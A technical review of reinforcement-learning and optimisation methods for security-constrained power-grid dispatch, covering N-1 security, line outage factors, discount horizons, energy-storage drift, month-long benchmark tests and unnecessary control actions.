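# Reinforcement Learning for Security-Constrained Power-Grid Dispatch: Stability and Safety under Renewable Uncertainty

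## Power-grid dispatch, security limits and learned policies

Dispatch is the decision, made every few minutes, of how much power each generator and storage unit on an electricity grid delivers. Grid operators make it with optimisation software that takes the expected demand, the prices at which power plants offer to run and the limits of the equipment, and computes the cheapest set of outputs that meets the demand within those limits. Wind and solar plants complicate dispatch because their output varies with the weather, and other plants have to cover the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. Over roughly the last ten years, researchers have trained neural networks to make dispatch decisions by reinforcement learning, which improves a decision rule by trial and error, usually on a simulated grid. The trained rule is called a policy, and it maps the observed state of the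 grid to an action. Whether a policy can keep costs low for weeks without breaking the grid's limits depends first on what those limits are.

### Who decides, and within which limits

In the organised electricity markets of the United States, an independent operator that owns no transmission lines recomputes the dispatch centrally every five minutes (Ela, Chen and Gillain, *System and Market Operations*). In Europe, trading between companies settles most of the schedule, and the transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage network, adjust it where the network cannot carry the scheduled power. Changing an existing schedule in this way is called redispatch, and ordering a wind or solar plant to produce less than it could is called curtailment. Neighbouring European operators coordinate this work by region, and in July 2026 the EU agency for energy regulators, ACER (2026), amended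 the rules for how operators in the Core region share the costs.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes a dispatch cycle in its training course *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025). Before each cycle, a security analysis combines live measurements, a model of the network and a list of possible failures. It produces the line limits that matter at that moment and a shift factor for each plant, which is the effect of one more megawatt from that plant on the flow over a limited line. The five-minute dispatch program combines these with the plants' offers and physical limits to compute a target output for each plant, awards of reserve capacity, and prices. A separate control loop adjusts some plants' output every four seconds to hold the grid's frequency at 60 Hz. Learned dispatch policies replace the five-minute program, or the human operator's redispatch and switching decisions, but not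 the four-second loop.

Electricity production has to match consumption at every moment. According to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a surplus pushes the grid's frequency above 60 Hz, a shortfall pulls it below, and a very low frequency triggers automatic disconnection of customers.

Each generator has a minimum and a maximum output that it can sustain, and a ramp rate, the speed at which it can move between them. For each cycle, ERCOT uses the ramp rate to calculate the range of outputs the plant can reach within five minutes from its current output. Reserves are capacity that the operator pays plants to hold back for failures and forecast errors. Capacity can be committed only once, so a plant's output plus all its upward reserves must stay within its maximum. ERCOT also limits batteries by their stored energy. A battery that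 sells non-spinning reserve, a slow product with a four-hour duration, needs enough charge to deliver it for that long. ERCOT checks this against the battery's state of charge, its stored energy as a share of its energy capacity.

Current heats a transmission line, so each line has a thermal limit on its flow. Line loading is the flow divided by that limit, and a line is overloaded when its loading exceeds 1. Operators can't directly set the flow on an ordinary alternating-current line, because power spreads over every available path between plants and customers. They change flows by adjusting what the plants produce or by switching lines and connections.

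Operators also plan for equipment failures. A grid has N-1 security if every limit still holds after the loss of any single line or generator. FERC explains that because a failure can come at any time, operators have to run the grid in a preventive mode, in which the present dispatch can already withstand the loss. European operators follow the same criterion. In the wording of the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, the elements that remain in operation must accommodate the new situation without violating operational security limits. The legal basis is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which is still in force. After a failure, US operators have at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within normal limits and into a state that can withstand the next one. In most areas they also prepare for the simultaneous loss of two or more elements.

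Preventive security means that the present dispatch achieves N-1 security without corrective action after a failure. Security-constrained dispatch is the cheapest dispatch that meets demand and maintains N-1 security.

### Security-constrained dispatch in equations

Dispatch software commonly relies on a linear approximation of power flow. Ronellenfitsch, Manik and colleagues (2016), in *Dual theory of transmission line outages*, start from the flow on a line $\ell$ that runs from point $m$ of the network to point $n$ (engineers call such points buses):

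$$F_\ell = b_\ell\,(\theta_m - \theta_n)$$

Here $b_\ell$ is the line's susceptance, which measures how readily it carries power, and $\theta$ is the voltage angle, the timing of the alternating voltage at a bus relative to the others. At every bus the net outgoing flow must equal the power injected there. Together these conditions make every flow a linear function of the injections $P_i$:

$$F_\ell = \sum_i H_{\ell i}\,P_i$$

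The coefficient $H_{\ell i}$ is a power transfer distribution factor, which is the change in flow on line $\ell$ when bus $i$ injects one more megawatt and a fixed reference bus absorbs it.

When line $\ell$ fails, its flow shifts to the other lines in fixed proportions. The flow on line $k$ after the outage is

$$F_k^{(\ell)} = F_k + L_{k\ell}\,F_\ell, \qquad L_{k\ell} = \frac{H_{km}-H_{kn}}{1-(H_{\ell m}-H_{\ell n})}$$

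where $L_{k\ell}$ is the line outage distribution factor, the share of the failed line's flow that ends up on line $k$. Flores, Sang and McGarry (2026), in *Line Outage Impact Factor (LOIF)*, derive it with a trick that avoids removing the line at all. Leave the line in place, inject a fictitious amount $f$ at its start and withdraw the same amount at its end. Part of $f$ travels along the line itself; call that share $h = H_{\ell m}-H_{\ell n}$. Now choose $f$ so that the line's total flow, $F_\ell + hf$, equals $f$ exactly. The fictitious injection then supplies everything the line carries, the line exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, and the other lines behave as if it had gone. Solving for $f$ gives $F_\ell/(1-h)$, and multiplying by the sensitivity of line $k$ gives the formula. If $h = 1$ the line is the only path between its two ends, the denominator is zero, and the outage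 splits the grid in two.

The factor alone is a poor guide to severity, as Flores and colleagues point out, because a small share of a heavily used line can matter more than a large share of an idle one. What counts is the product $L_{k\ell}F_\ell$, and that product enters the dispatch problem. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026), in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, write the preventive version in essentially this form:

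$$\min_{p}\ \sum_g c_g(p_g)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g p_g = \sum_i d_i, \qquad p_g^{\min}\le p_g\le p_g^{\max}$$

$$|F_\ell|\le r_\ell \quad \text{for every line } \ell$$

$$|F_k + L_{k\ell}F_\ell|\le r_k^{C} \quad \text{for every line } k \text{ and every outage } \ell\neq k$$

The outputs $p_g$ are the unknowns, $c_g$ is each plant's cost (a quadratic function in most studies, an offer curve in a market), and $d_i$ is the net load at bus $i$. The normal rating $r_\ell$ applies while all lines are in service. The emergency rating $r_k^{C}$, which is often higher, is the flow a line can carry for a limited time after a failure. The list of outages excludes those that would split the grid. Operators add ramp limits, $|p_{g,t}-p_{g,t-1}|\le R_g\,\Delta t$, which tie each dispatch to the previous one. They also add reserve requirements and constraints for the loss of a generator, whose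 output the remaining units must replace.

The last family of constraints makes the problem large because it pairs every line with every outage. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi count about 23 million constraints on a network of 2,000 buses. Very few of them affect the optimum. Across 43 test networks, a median of five were binding at the optimum for at least one sampled demand pattern.

The linear model leaves out voltage levels, line losses and reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that sustains voltage but delivers no net energy. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration...* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the full nonlinear equations, with limits on voltage and reactive power at each interval. These equations represent the physics more closely but are harder to solve, because the problem is no longer convex and a solver can stop at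 a solution that is only locally best.

### A grid with two lines

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect generator A to bus B. Generator A sells power at $20 per MWh. Bus B has 150 MW of demand, a generator that costs $60 per MWh and, at times, a wind farm that costs nothing to run. Emergency ratings equal normal ratings, and generator B is large enough to replace A if A fails.

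Without wind, the cheapest dispatch takes all 150 MW from A and costs 150 × 20 = 3,000 dollars an hour. Each line carries 75 MW, a loading of 0.75, which is within its limit. But each line carries half of any transfer from A to B, so the outage factor is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and if one line fails, its whole flow moves to the other. The remaining line would then carry 75 + 1 × 75 = 150 MW, 50% above its limit.

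N-1 security therefore requires $0.5\,p_A + 0.5\,p_A \le 100$, which limits A to 100 MW. Generator B supplies the other 50 MW at three times the price, raising the total cost to 100 × 20 + 50 × 60 = 5,000 dollars an hour. The operator pays an extra 2,000 dollars for security in every hour when no line fails.

| Dispatch | Wind (MW) | A (MW) | B (MW) | Loading of each line | Loading of the surviving line after an outage | Cost (dollars per hour) |
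|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, ignoring outages | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3,000 |
| Secure | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5,000 |
| Secure | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3,200 |
| Secure | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

Wind power at B is worth more than its share of the energy. Up to 50 MW, each megawatt replaces one from the expensive generator and saves 60 dollars an hour. Beyond that, each megawatt replaces one from A and saves 20 dollars an hour. When the wind drops, the expensive generator has to increase its output fast enough to make up the loss.

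The cost of security depends heavily on the emergency rating, which is the power a line can carry for a while after a failure. If each line's emergency rating were 120 MW, A could produce 120 MW and the cost would fall to 4,200 dollars. At 150 MW, the cheap dispatch would pass the test and security would add no cost. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi follow a convention of their field and set emergency ratings at 1.5 times the normal ones in most of their experiments, because with equal ratings almost no instance of their 118-bus and 500-bus networks had a secure dispatch. Readers should check this ratio first when a paper claims that its method keeps a benchmark grid N-1 secure.

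### Why researchers try learning

The problem above already has good solvers, and researchers who train policies for it usually give speed as a reason. A neural network does its heavy computation during training and then produces decisions almost instantly. For the linear problem this advantage is small. On a 118-bus network, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi needed 286 milliseconds to solve the full problem. Keeping only the nine constraints that had ever been binding in their training data reduced this to 1.2 milliseconds, with no violations in 3,000 test cases. A network they trained to output the dispatch directly took 0.05 milliseconds but violated at least one constraint in every case. All of these times are negligible in a five-minute cycle. Speed matters more when the problem includes physics that the linear model omits. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep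 Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, argue that optimisation with the grid's dynamic behaviour among its constraints is usually too slow for real-time use except on small systems.

Uncertainty is another reason to use reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Making and Control in Power Systems*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2021) note that renewable output and customer behaviour are hard to model, and that model-free training can learn from observed outcomes without an explicit model of either. Robust, stochastic and rolling-horizon optimisation also handle uncertain inputs, so this argument depends on how well each approach does so.

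The case for learning is strongest for switching. A topology action switches a line or regroups the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. It costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch in the two-line example costs 2,000 dollars an hour. The trouble is the number of options. In a substation with two busbars (the conductors to which lines and plants connect), Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count

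$$2^{\,N_{\text{lines}}+N_g+N_l-1} - 2^{\,N_g+N_l} - 1$$

arrangements, where $N_{\text{lines}}$, $N_g$ and $N_l$ are the numbers of lines, generators and loads that connect there. Four lines, two generators and one load give 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. Some single substations in their larger test grids have more than 65,000 arrangements, and two of those together would have over four billion. Exact optimisation cannot search such a space at realistic scale, and operators today choose switching actions from experience. Learning does not escape the problem entirely either. *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that its designers built with grid operators, ranks sampled actions by how long the simulated grid keeps running under them and offers the policy a shortlist. At the easiest level of its 14-bus grid the list has 50 entries.

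### Dispatch as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning needs a description of the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the policy $\pi$ receives a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state according to a transition rule, which may include chance. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

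$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Its value has practical consequences at the pace of dispatch. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost that arises a full day later, 288 steps on, counts for about 5.5 per cent of the same cost now.

For dispatch, Tu and colleagues define the state as the demand at every bus plus each generator's output in the previous interval. The policy needs the previous outputs because ramp limits restrict how quickly generators can change them. The action sets each generator's power and voltage. The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of generation cost and violations of limits on line loading, voltage, reactive power and ramping. The transition combines the power-flow equations with changes in demand, and is computed by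 a simulator rather than written as a formula.

In the two-line grid the state could be the demand and available wind at B together with the last outputs, and the action the output of generator B, with A supplying the rest. A natural reward is

$$r = -\left(20\,p_A + 60\,p_B + \mu\,\max(0,\;p_A-100)\right)$$

with $\mu$ a penalty for each megawatt of overload that a line failure would cause. Shifting one megawatt from A to B costs 40 dollars an hour, so everything depends on whether $\mu$ is larger than 40. At $\mu = 30$ the insecure dispatch scores −4,500 and the secure one −5,000, and the best policy under this reward is the one that breaks N-1 security. At $\mu = 50$ the insecure dispatch scores −5,500 and the order reverses. In the optimisation problem the limit is a constraint that no price can buy off. In ordinary reinforcement learning it is one more cost, and a variant called constrained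 reinforcement learning, which keeps violations out of the reward and holds their expected total under a threshold, exists largely for this reason.

Training repeats a short loop many thousands of times. Tu and colleagues use an algorithm called TD3, and apart from the scores from a language model that they mix into the reward, their loop is standard:

1. The policy network receives the state and puts out an action. The program adds random noise, so that training also tries actions the current policy would not choose.
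2. The simulator applies the action, solves the power-flow equations, moves demand on by one interval, and returns the reward and the next state.
3. The program stores this step in a memory and draws a random batch of earlier steps from it.
4. With the batch it corrects two further networks, the critics, which estimate the discounted reward that follows from an action in a given state. Their target is the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the lower of the two estimates for the next state; taking the lower one counteracts a known tendency to overestimate.
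5. Every few rounds it adjusts the policy network towards actions that the critics rate more highly.

Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and each dispatch decision takes one pass through the network.

Almost all of this work is done in simulation. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found training on real equipment mainly in low-risk settings such as the energy management of buildings. The simulator therefore determines what a policy can learn, and simulators differ widely. An episode is one simulated run, from a starting state to a fixed end or a collapse. In *RL2Grid*, which uses a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, an episode lasts a month in five-minute steps, which amounts to more than 8,000 decisions. *RL2Grid* includes ramp limits and waiting times before an operator may reconnect a line, and some versions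 add maintenance and random line failures. Papadopoulos and colleagues train on a nine-bus grid with 60,000 generated episodes of 20 steps each, in which demand drifts at random and sometimes jumps by about half. They chose the size and frequency of these changes by hand because they had no representative records of real load deviations. Their results are a fair test of whether the method can work, but only weak evidence of how it would perform in a real control room, where changes follow a different pattern.

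### Three meanings of stability

Papers on learned dispatch use the word "stable" for three properties that have little to do with one another.

Training convergence is a property of the learning procedure, reached when the reward stops changing much and repeated runs produce similar policies. Chen and colleagues list high variance and local optima among the known weaknesses of methods that adjust a policy directly, and the "more stable training behavior" that Tu and colleagues report also concerns convergence. Runs of the same training procedure can produce very different results. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi trained a constraint predictor, which is not a reinforcement-learning policy, from five random starting points, and the share of test cases with a violation was 0.0, 1.6, 4.4, 7.7 and 23.0 per cent. Smooth convergence does not show that a policy is safe. In the two-line example with a penalty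 of 30 dollars, successful training settles on the insecure dispatch every time.

Dynamic stability is the physical grid's ability to settle after a disturbance, which engineers see in its oscillations, voltage and frequency. IEEE's *Power system stability* gives the standard definition, the ability to regain a state of operating equilibrium with the bulk of the system intact. Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, extended the classification to cover the fast power electronics now found throughout the grid, including in the inverters that connect wind farms, solar plants and batteries. The equations of security-constrained dispatch do not model oscillations. They compare one steady state with another and assume that the grid gets from the first to the second. Papadopoulos and colleagues identify the same problem in earlier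 learned policies trained only to avoid overloads, which may choose operating points that respect every thermal limit but leave the grid poorly damped, so that oscillations die away slowly after a fault.

A policy sustains operation on a given grid if it keeps that grid running for days and weeks as demand and weather change. The usual measure is the survival rate, the share of an episode's time steps that pass before the simulated grid collapses. This measure is useful, but it can hide insecure operation. In the two-line grid, a policy that always takes 150 MW from A has a survival rate of 100 per cent in any episode in which neither line fails, although it is never N-1 secure. The survival rate can also hide a gradual loss of flexibility. If a policy has drained a battery by evening or left a plant's output too low to ramp up in time, this causes no overload until the operator needs that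 battery or plant.

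## Operation over weeks: stored energy, ramp limits and delayed costs

A dispatch decision changes which decisions are possible later. It moves energy into or out of storage, sets the level from which each generator has to ramp, and may push a line towards automatic disconnection. These effects often don't appear in the current interval's cost or line loadings, so a policy can run a simulated grid well for a day and fail to keep it running in the second week.

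### How one decision limits the next

Storage carries a decision forward most directly. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, describe a storage unit by

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \Delta t\left(\eta_{\text{ch}}P_t^{\text{ch}} - \frac{P_t^{\text{dis}}}{\eta_{\text{dis}}}\right)$$

where $E_t$ is the stored energy, $P^{\text{ch}}$ and $P^{\text{dis}}$ are the charging and discharging power, and the efficiencies $\eta$, both at most 1, account for losses. Energy that the unit delivers at noon is missing in the evening. In some plants the stored energy also limits the power. Park, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. When its upper reservoir is nearly empty, the water pressure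 is lower and the turbine can deliver only about 70 per cent of its rated power.

Generators carry their last output forward. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, define the room that a generator has to move in one step as

$$\underline{r} = \min(P - P^{\min},\; R^{\downarrow}), \qquad \overline{r} = \min(P^{\max} - P,\; R^{\uparrow})$$

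with $P$ its present output and $R^{\downarrow}$ and $R^{\uparrow}$ its ramp limits per step. Suppose that generator B in the two-line grid can change its output by 20 MW per five-minute step. Wind supplies 50 MW, A supplies 100 MW and B runs at zero, which is the cheapest secure dispatch. The wind then drops to 25 MW in the next step and to zero in the one after. B can reach only 20 and then 40 MW, so A has to deliver 105 and then 110 MW, above its secure limit of 100. If B had been running at 10 MW beforehand, it could have covered the whole loss. That precaution costs 10 × (60 − 20) = 400 dollars an hour for as long as the wind might drop, and a dispatch that considers only the present interval never pays it.

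Line overloads also have delayed effects. Simulators imitate protection equipment with a counter that runs while a line's loading stays above 1. In the model of Hu and colleagues, a line trips after 30 minutes of overload, and the controller can't reconnect it for another four hours. The first overloaded steps do little harm, but the trip shifts the line's flow onto neighbouring lines for at least 48 steps. Deliberate switching also limits later actions. In the benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues use, a line or substation that has just been changed stays locked for three steps.

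Such delays make both operation and learning harder. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) examined why their switching policies failed on larger networks in *MARL2GRID-TR*, a benchmark in which several policies share one grid. They attribute the failures partly to overload penalties that arrive late and from distant lines, which makes it hard for training to link a penalty to the action that caused it. They also note that, because of cooldowns and disconnections, many early random actions lead to states from which no later action can recover.

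### Drift in a large store

Suppose a policy always schedules 5 MW too little generation, and a 2,000 MWh store that starts half full makes up the difference. The store loses 5 × 24 = 120 MWh a day, or 6 per cent of its capacity, so after one day its state of charge is 44 per cent instead of 50. Charging at midday and discharging in the evening can easily move the state of charge by several times as much within a day, so a one-day test would hardly show the error. But the initial 1,000 MWh lasts only 200 hours at this rate, so the store is empty on the ninth day.

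Errors that cancel on average can also empty the store, because charging and discharging lose energy. If the mismatch alternates equally between a 50 MW surplus and a 50 MW deficit, and the store loses 5 per cent in each direction, its stored energy rises at 47.5 MW during surpluses and falls at 52.6 MW during deficits. The average drain is about 2.6 MW, which empties the half-full store in a little more than 16 days.

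Some published tests are too short to reveal either kind of drift. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) caps its episodes at 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours at five minutes a step. A steady 5 MW error would lower the store's level by about 4 percentage points in that time.

### Why training discounts the problem away

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a cost one day ahead keeps about 5.5 per cent of its value, and the cost of an empty store at 200 hours (2,400 steps) keeps practically none. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps ahead over which costs affect a policy's training.

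| Discount factor per five-minute step | Rough reach, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Weight of a cost after one day | Weight of a cost after 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 minutes | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 8.3 hours | 5.5% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.999 | 3.5 days | 75% | 9% |
| 0.9997 | 11.6 days | 92% | 49% |

The weight a controller gives to delayed costs depends as much on the step length as on the discount factor. In *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2026) chose a factor of 0.999 for a battery controller so that training would still account for a battery running low because of a mistake made hours earlier. Their steps last one minute, so the factor is equivalent to about 0.995 with five-minute steps, and a cost one day ahead is weighted at 24 per cent of its value.

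A short reach does not always cause failure. Suppose that a collapse brings an immediate penalty of 50 points and also ends a reward of about 1 point per step, roughly the scale that Hu and colleagues use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lost future reward is about 100 points, and the discounted total of 150 first exceeds one point when the collapse is about 500 steps, or 42 hours, away. The drifting store then still holds some 200 MWh. If the generators have 100 MW to spare, the policy can refill the store within a day and avoid the collapse. If they are already near their maximum during a cold, windless week, 42 hours is too short. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same calculation gives a little over three hours.

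Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 makes learning harder, because the agent must then predict a total that includes hundreds or thousands of later steps of weather, demand and line failures, and the effect of one action is hard to find among them. Marchesini and colleagues tried 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 in their search over training settings for *RL2Grid*, and 0.9 gave the best results. That value has an effective horizon of less than an hour, although their episodes last a month.

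### Steering the state of charge

Hu and colleagues tested how much it helps a controller to take stored energy into account. Their simulated network has 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and one 2,000 MWh energy store that starts a quarter full. The controller sets ten of the generators to 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 MW each, and the other twelve simulate wind and solar plants. The store absorbs any remaining surplus and covers any remaining deficit. A run ends early if the store reaches its limit, the network breaks apart, or supply and demand no longer match. A full run lasts 3,000 five-minute steps, a little over ten days.

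One rule used perfect load data to choose the generator levels that best matched the current net load. It survived an average of 2,106 steps, about a week, with a standard deviation of 1,007 steps across the five test scenarios. Line loadings gave almost no warning of failure, as at least one line was overloaded in only 0.03 per cent of steps. The rule failed because the stored energy drifted. The generators move in steps of 20 MW, so the rule leaves a remainder of up to 10 MW even when the net load is within their range, and the store loses energy in conversion each time it covers a remainder.

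A second rule aimed for the same balance plus a correction:

$$P^{\text{rec}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{0.5\,\overline{E} - E_t}{12\ \text{h}},\; -100,\; 100\right)\ \text{MW}$$

Here $\overline{E}$ is the capacity of the store, and "clip" keeps the result between the two bounds. At the start, with 500 MWh stored, the generators produce about 42 MW more than the net load, and this surplus shrinks as the store approaches half full. This rule lasted all 3,000 steps in all five scenarios. In the drift example, it would stop the decline early, because the correction equals the 5 MW error once the store is 60 MWh below its target. The state of charge would then settle at about 47 per cent.

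The team also trained five policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward for each step starts at 1 and loses points for mismatch, overloads, line trips and use of the store. It also includes the term

$$-10\left[\max(0,\;0.4-q)^2 + \max(0,\;q-0.6)^2\right]$$

where $q$ is the state of charge. At 25 per cent the term costs 0.225 points per step, and at zero it costs 1.6, more than a step can earn. All 75 test runs under normal load variation reached 3,000 steps, including the 50 in which the policy received imperfect load data.

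Hu and colleagues kept most of their training software's defaults, including a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective training horizon of about eight hours. The policies nevertheless lasted ten days. The state-of-charge term makes this possible, at least in principle, because it turns a failure days away into a penalty in the current step. The comparison does not prove that the term was necessary, since it includes no policy trained without it. The setting is also forgiving. The simulator leaves out voltage, reactive power and generator ramp limits, so a plant can jump from 0 to 80 MW in five minutes. A simple rule with three parameters did as well on survival as policies trained for two million steps.

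Omidi and colleagues give a second measure of the effect of drift, in terms of battery size. Their battery smooths a solar plant's output so that it never changes by more than 10 per cent of the plant's rating per minute. The conventional controller acts only when the limit is about to be broken and ignores the state of charge. The learned controller must respect the same limit, but its reward penalises distance from a reference charge. On three real solar datasets, it needed 47.5 to 62.6 per cent less energy capacity than the conventional controller, but only 8.7 to 10.4 per cent less power capacity. Since both controllers face the same sudden ramps, most of the reduction probably comes from keeping the charge near the middle of its range. However, each training day starts at the reference charge, so the policy never trains on drift that builds up from one day to the next.

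### Month-long tests

Some failures appear only in tests longer than a day. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) tested policies on 100 three-week episodes that they had not met in training. A PPO policy that switches lines and substations lasted 13.5 days on average and completed 37 episodes, while simpler policies trained to imitate it completed 59. An agent that never acted lasted 5.5 days on average, so a one-day test on this grid could hardly distinguish a trained policy from no policy.

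*RL2Grid* has the same purpose on a larger scale. Marchesini and colleagues, some of whom work for the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, built 39 tasks on seven versions of three test grids. Episodes last a month, compared with a week in most earlier work. In the redispatch tasks, the policy sets a continuous adjustment for every generator and any batteries on the grid. The reward combines survival, line overloads and the economic cost of the adjustments. A line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than two steps.

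Three standard algorithms did poorly at continuous redispatch. SAC and TD3 both learn from stored past steps, and SAC also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

| Test grid in *RL2Grid* | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, with maintenance | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 36 buses, with maintenance and random line failures | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 118 buses, with maintenance | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
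| 118 buses, with maintenance, random line failures and batteries | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The best algorithm reached a survival rate between 0.08 and 0.25, or about two to seven days of a four-week episode. The training set-up may explain part of this weakness. Each run had at most 48 hours of computing time, the discount factor was 0.9, and the chosen reward weights were 0.1 for survival and 0.6 for economic cost. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, an independent study, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) found a similar result on the 14-bus grid, where PPO with redispatch survived 20.7 per cent of 8,064 steps, compared with 10.5 per cent for doing nothing.

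The later survival rates in *MARL2GRID-TR* look much better. On the 118-bus grid, Marchesini and colleagues report 0.67 for a single PPO policy and 0.58 for a team of policies, against 0.29 for doing nothing. They had changed several things at once. The reward depends only on the average line loading, a simple rule reconnects lines and leaves the grid alone while loadings are low, and the single policy trained for about 10 million steps. Episodes on this grid also last a week, so a survival rate of 0.67 means an average of 4.7 days, which is less than the seven days that 0.25 represents over four weeks. The two figures come from different settings and don't rank the methods, but survival rates should be converted into days before they are compared.

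Training for a month-long goal is also hard because the agent gets little feedback. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes four-week scenarios on the 14-bus grid that are scored only at a blackout or at the end. It compares several automated methods for designing a reward that gives useful feedback along the way. Only two found a reward that trained a policy to complete any of the 16 test scenarios.

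Instead of learning distant costs in advance, a controller can simulate the future each time it makes a decision. Zetto and colleagues combine a neural network with a search that simulates sequences of switching actions before choosing one. Their best version survived 98.4 per cent of the 8,064 steps on the 14-bus grid, averaged over four training runs. That grid has no batteries, so the result provides little evidence about drift. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use no learned policy. Their controller simulates each candidate action for only ten minutes. For longer horizons, it follows separate rules that prepare for scheduled line outages and keep room to lower generators' output. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios on a 118-bus grid with storage. Some of that success is specific to the benchmark, where simulated attacks on a region stop while one of its vulnerable lines is out of service. The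 controller exploits this by keeping such lines disconnected, which would not stop a real storm.

### Ending the day with enough energy

The end of a training episode distorts what the policy learns. If energy left in a store after the last step has no value, the best policy sells all of it before the end. This looks profitable over a one-day episode, but it leaves the store empty the next morning.

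Park and colleagues deal with this problem by fixing where the day must end. Their plant can pump or generate 100 MW and holds about 490 MWh, enough for 4.9 hours at full power. One policy commits hourly amounts for the next day's market, and another adjusts them by up to 10 MW every five minutes. Both have to leave the reservoir at 25 per cent of its usable volume. Three mechanisms work towards this target:

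1. The reward for the daily plan includes a terminal penalty, $\lambda e^2 + \lambda_{\text{hinge}}|e|$, where $e$ is the gap between the planned final charge and the target. A squared penalty alone becomes almost flat near the target, so small errors would hardly matter. The second part keeps a constant pressure on them.
2. The program overrides the plan for the last hour with the amount that would bring the reservoir exactly to 25 per cent.
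3. During operation, a restoration controller takes over for the last hour. It starts sooner, at most six hours before the end of the day, if closing the gap would need more than 90 per cent of what the plant can do per step.

The first two mechanisms were not enough. Park and colleagues tested three separately trained versions on 48 days of simulated prices, for 144 test days in total. The planned final charge was within one percentage point of the target on only 44 of them. On the worst day the plan ended at 52 per cent, because the plant could not deliver the correction needed in the last hour. With the restoration controller, the actual charge came within half a point of the target on 142 days, and the largest miss was 2.2 points.

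Returning the reservoir to its target is a delayed cost that can consume much of an apparent profit. The five-minute policy earned 389 dollars a day from its adjustments but paid 296 dollars a day to undo their effect on the reservoir. A test that stopped before the restoration would have overstated the policy's gain about fourfold.

The plant's changing power range is similarly misleading. The plant can't run at very low output, and its maximum depends on the water level, so a policy can sell power in the morning that the plant can't produce by evening. When Park and colleagues only penalised such sales in the reward, the policy kept making them and earned 4,270 dollars a day. When they restricted the plan to what the plant could deliver, undeliverable sales fell to a median of zero and earnings rose to 7,583 dollars a day.

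A fixed target makes a one-day test more informative, because every day starts from the same reserve and drift can't carry over. But a reservoir that has to return to 25 per cent every midnight can't save a windy Sunday's surplus for a calm Monday, and it starts each day with about 120 MWh whatever the morning's forecast. Park and colleagues took the 25 per cent as given and tested it on artificial prices, with no network around the plant. On a real grid, the right level would depend on the coming week's weather and on which generators are available.

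## Unnecessary control actions

A policy that manages its stored energy well can still move generators and open switches for no benefit. An action is unnecessary if removing it would leave cost and security no worse. To test this directly, the simulator is run twice from the same state and with the same weather, once with the action and once with idling in its place. Both runs have to continue for some time after the action, because its benefit may come later. In the two-line grid, keeping generator B at 10 MW before the wind drops seems to waste 400 dollars an hour until the drop arrives. The test also has to remove related actions together. If a plant raises its output by 10 MW and lowers it by 10 MW five minutes later, removing only the increase leaves the output 10 MW too low, even though neither change was needed.

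### How to count them

Studies of learned policies rarely run this test. They count actions instead, and each count shows a different part of the problem. For generators, the natural measure is the total movement over a day,

$$M = \sum_t \sum_g |p_{g,t} - p_{g,t-1}|$$

compared with the change that the net load required. A plant that climbs from 0 to 200 MW in the morning and returns at night moves 400 MW. A plant that alternates up and down by 10 MW every five minutes moves 288 × 10 = 2,880 MW and ends the day where it started.

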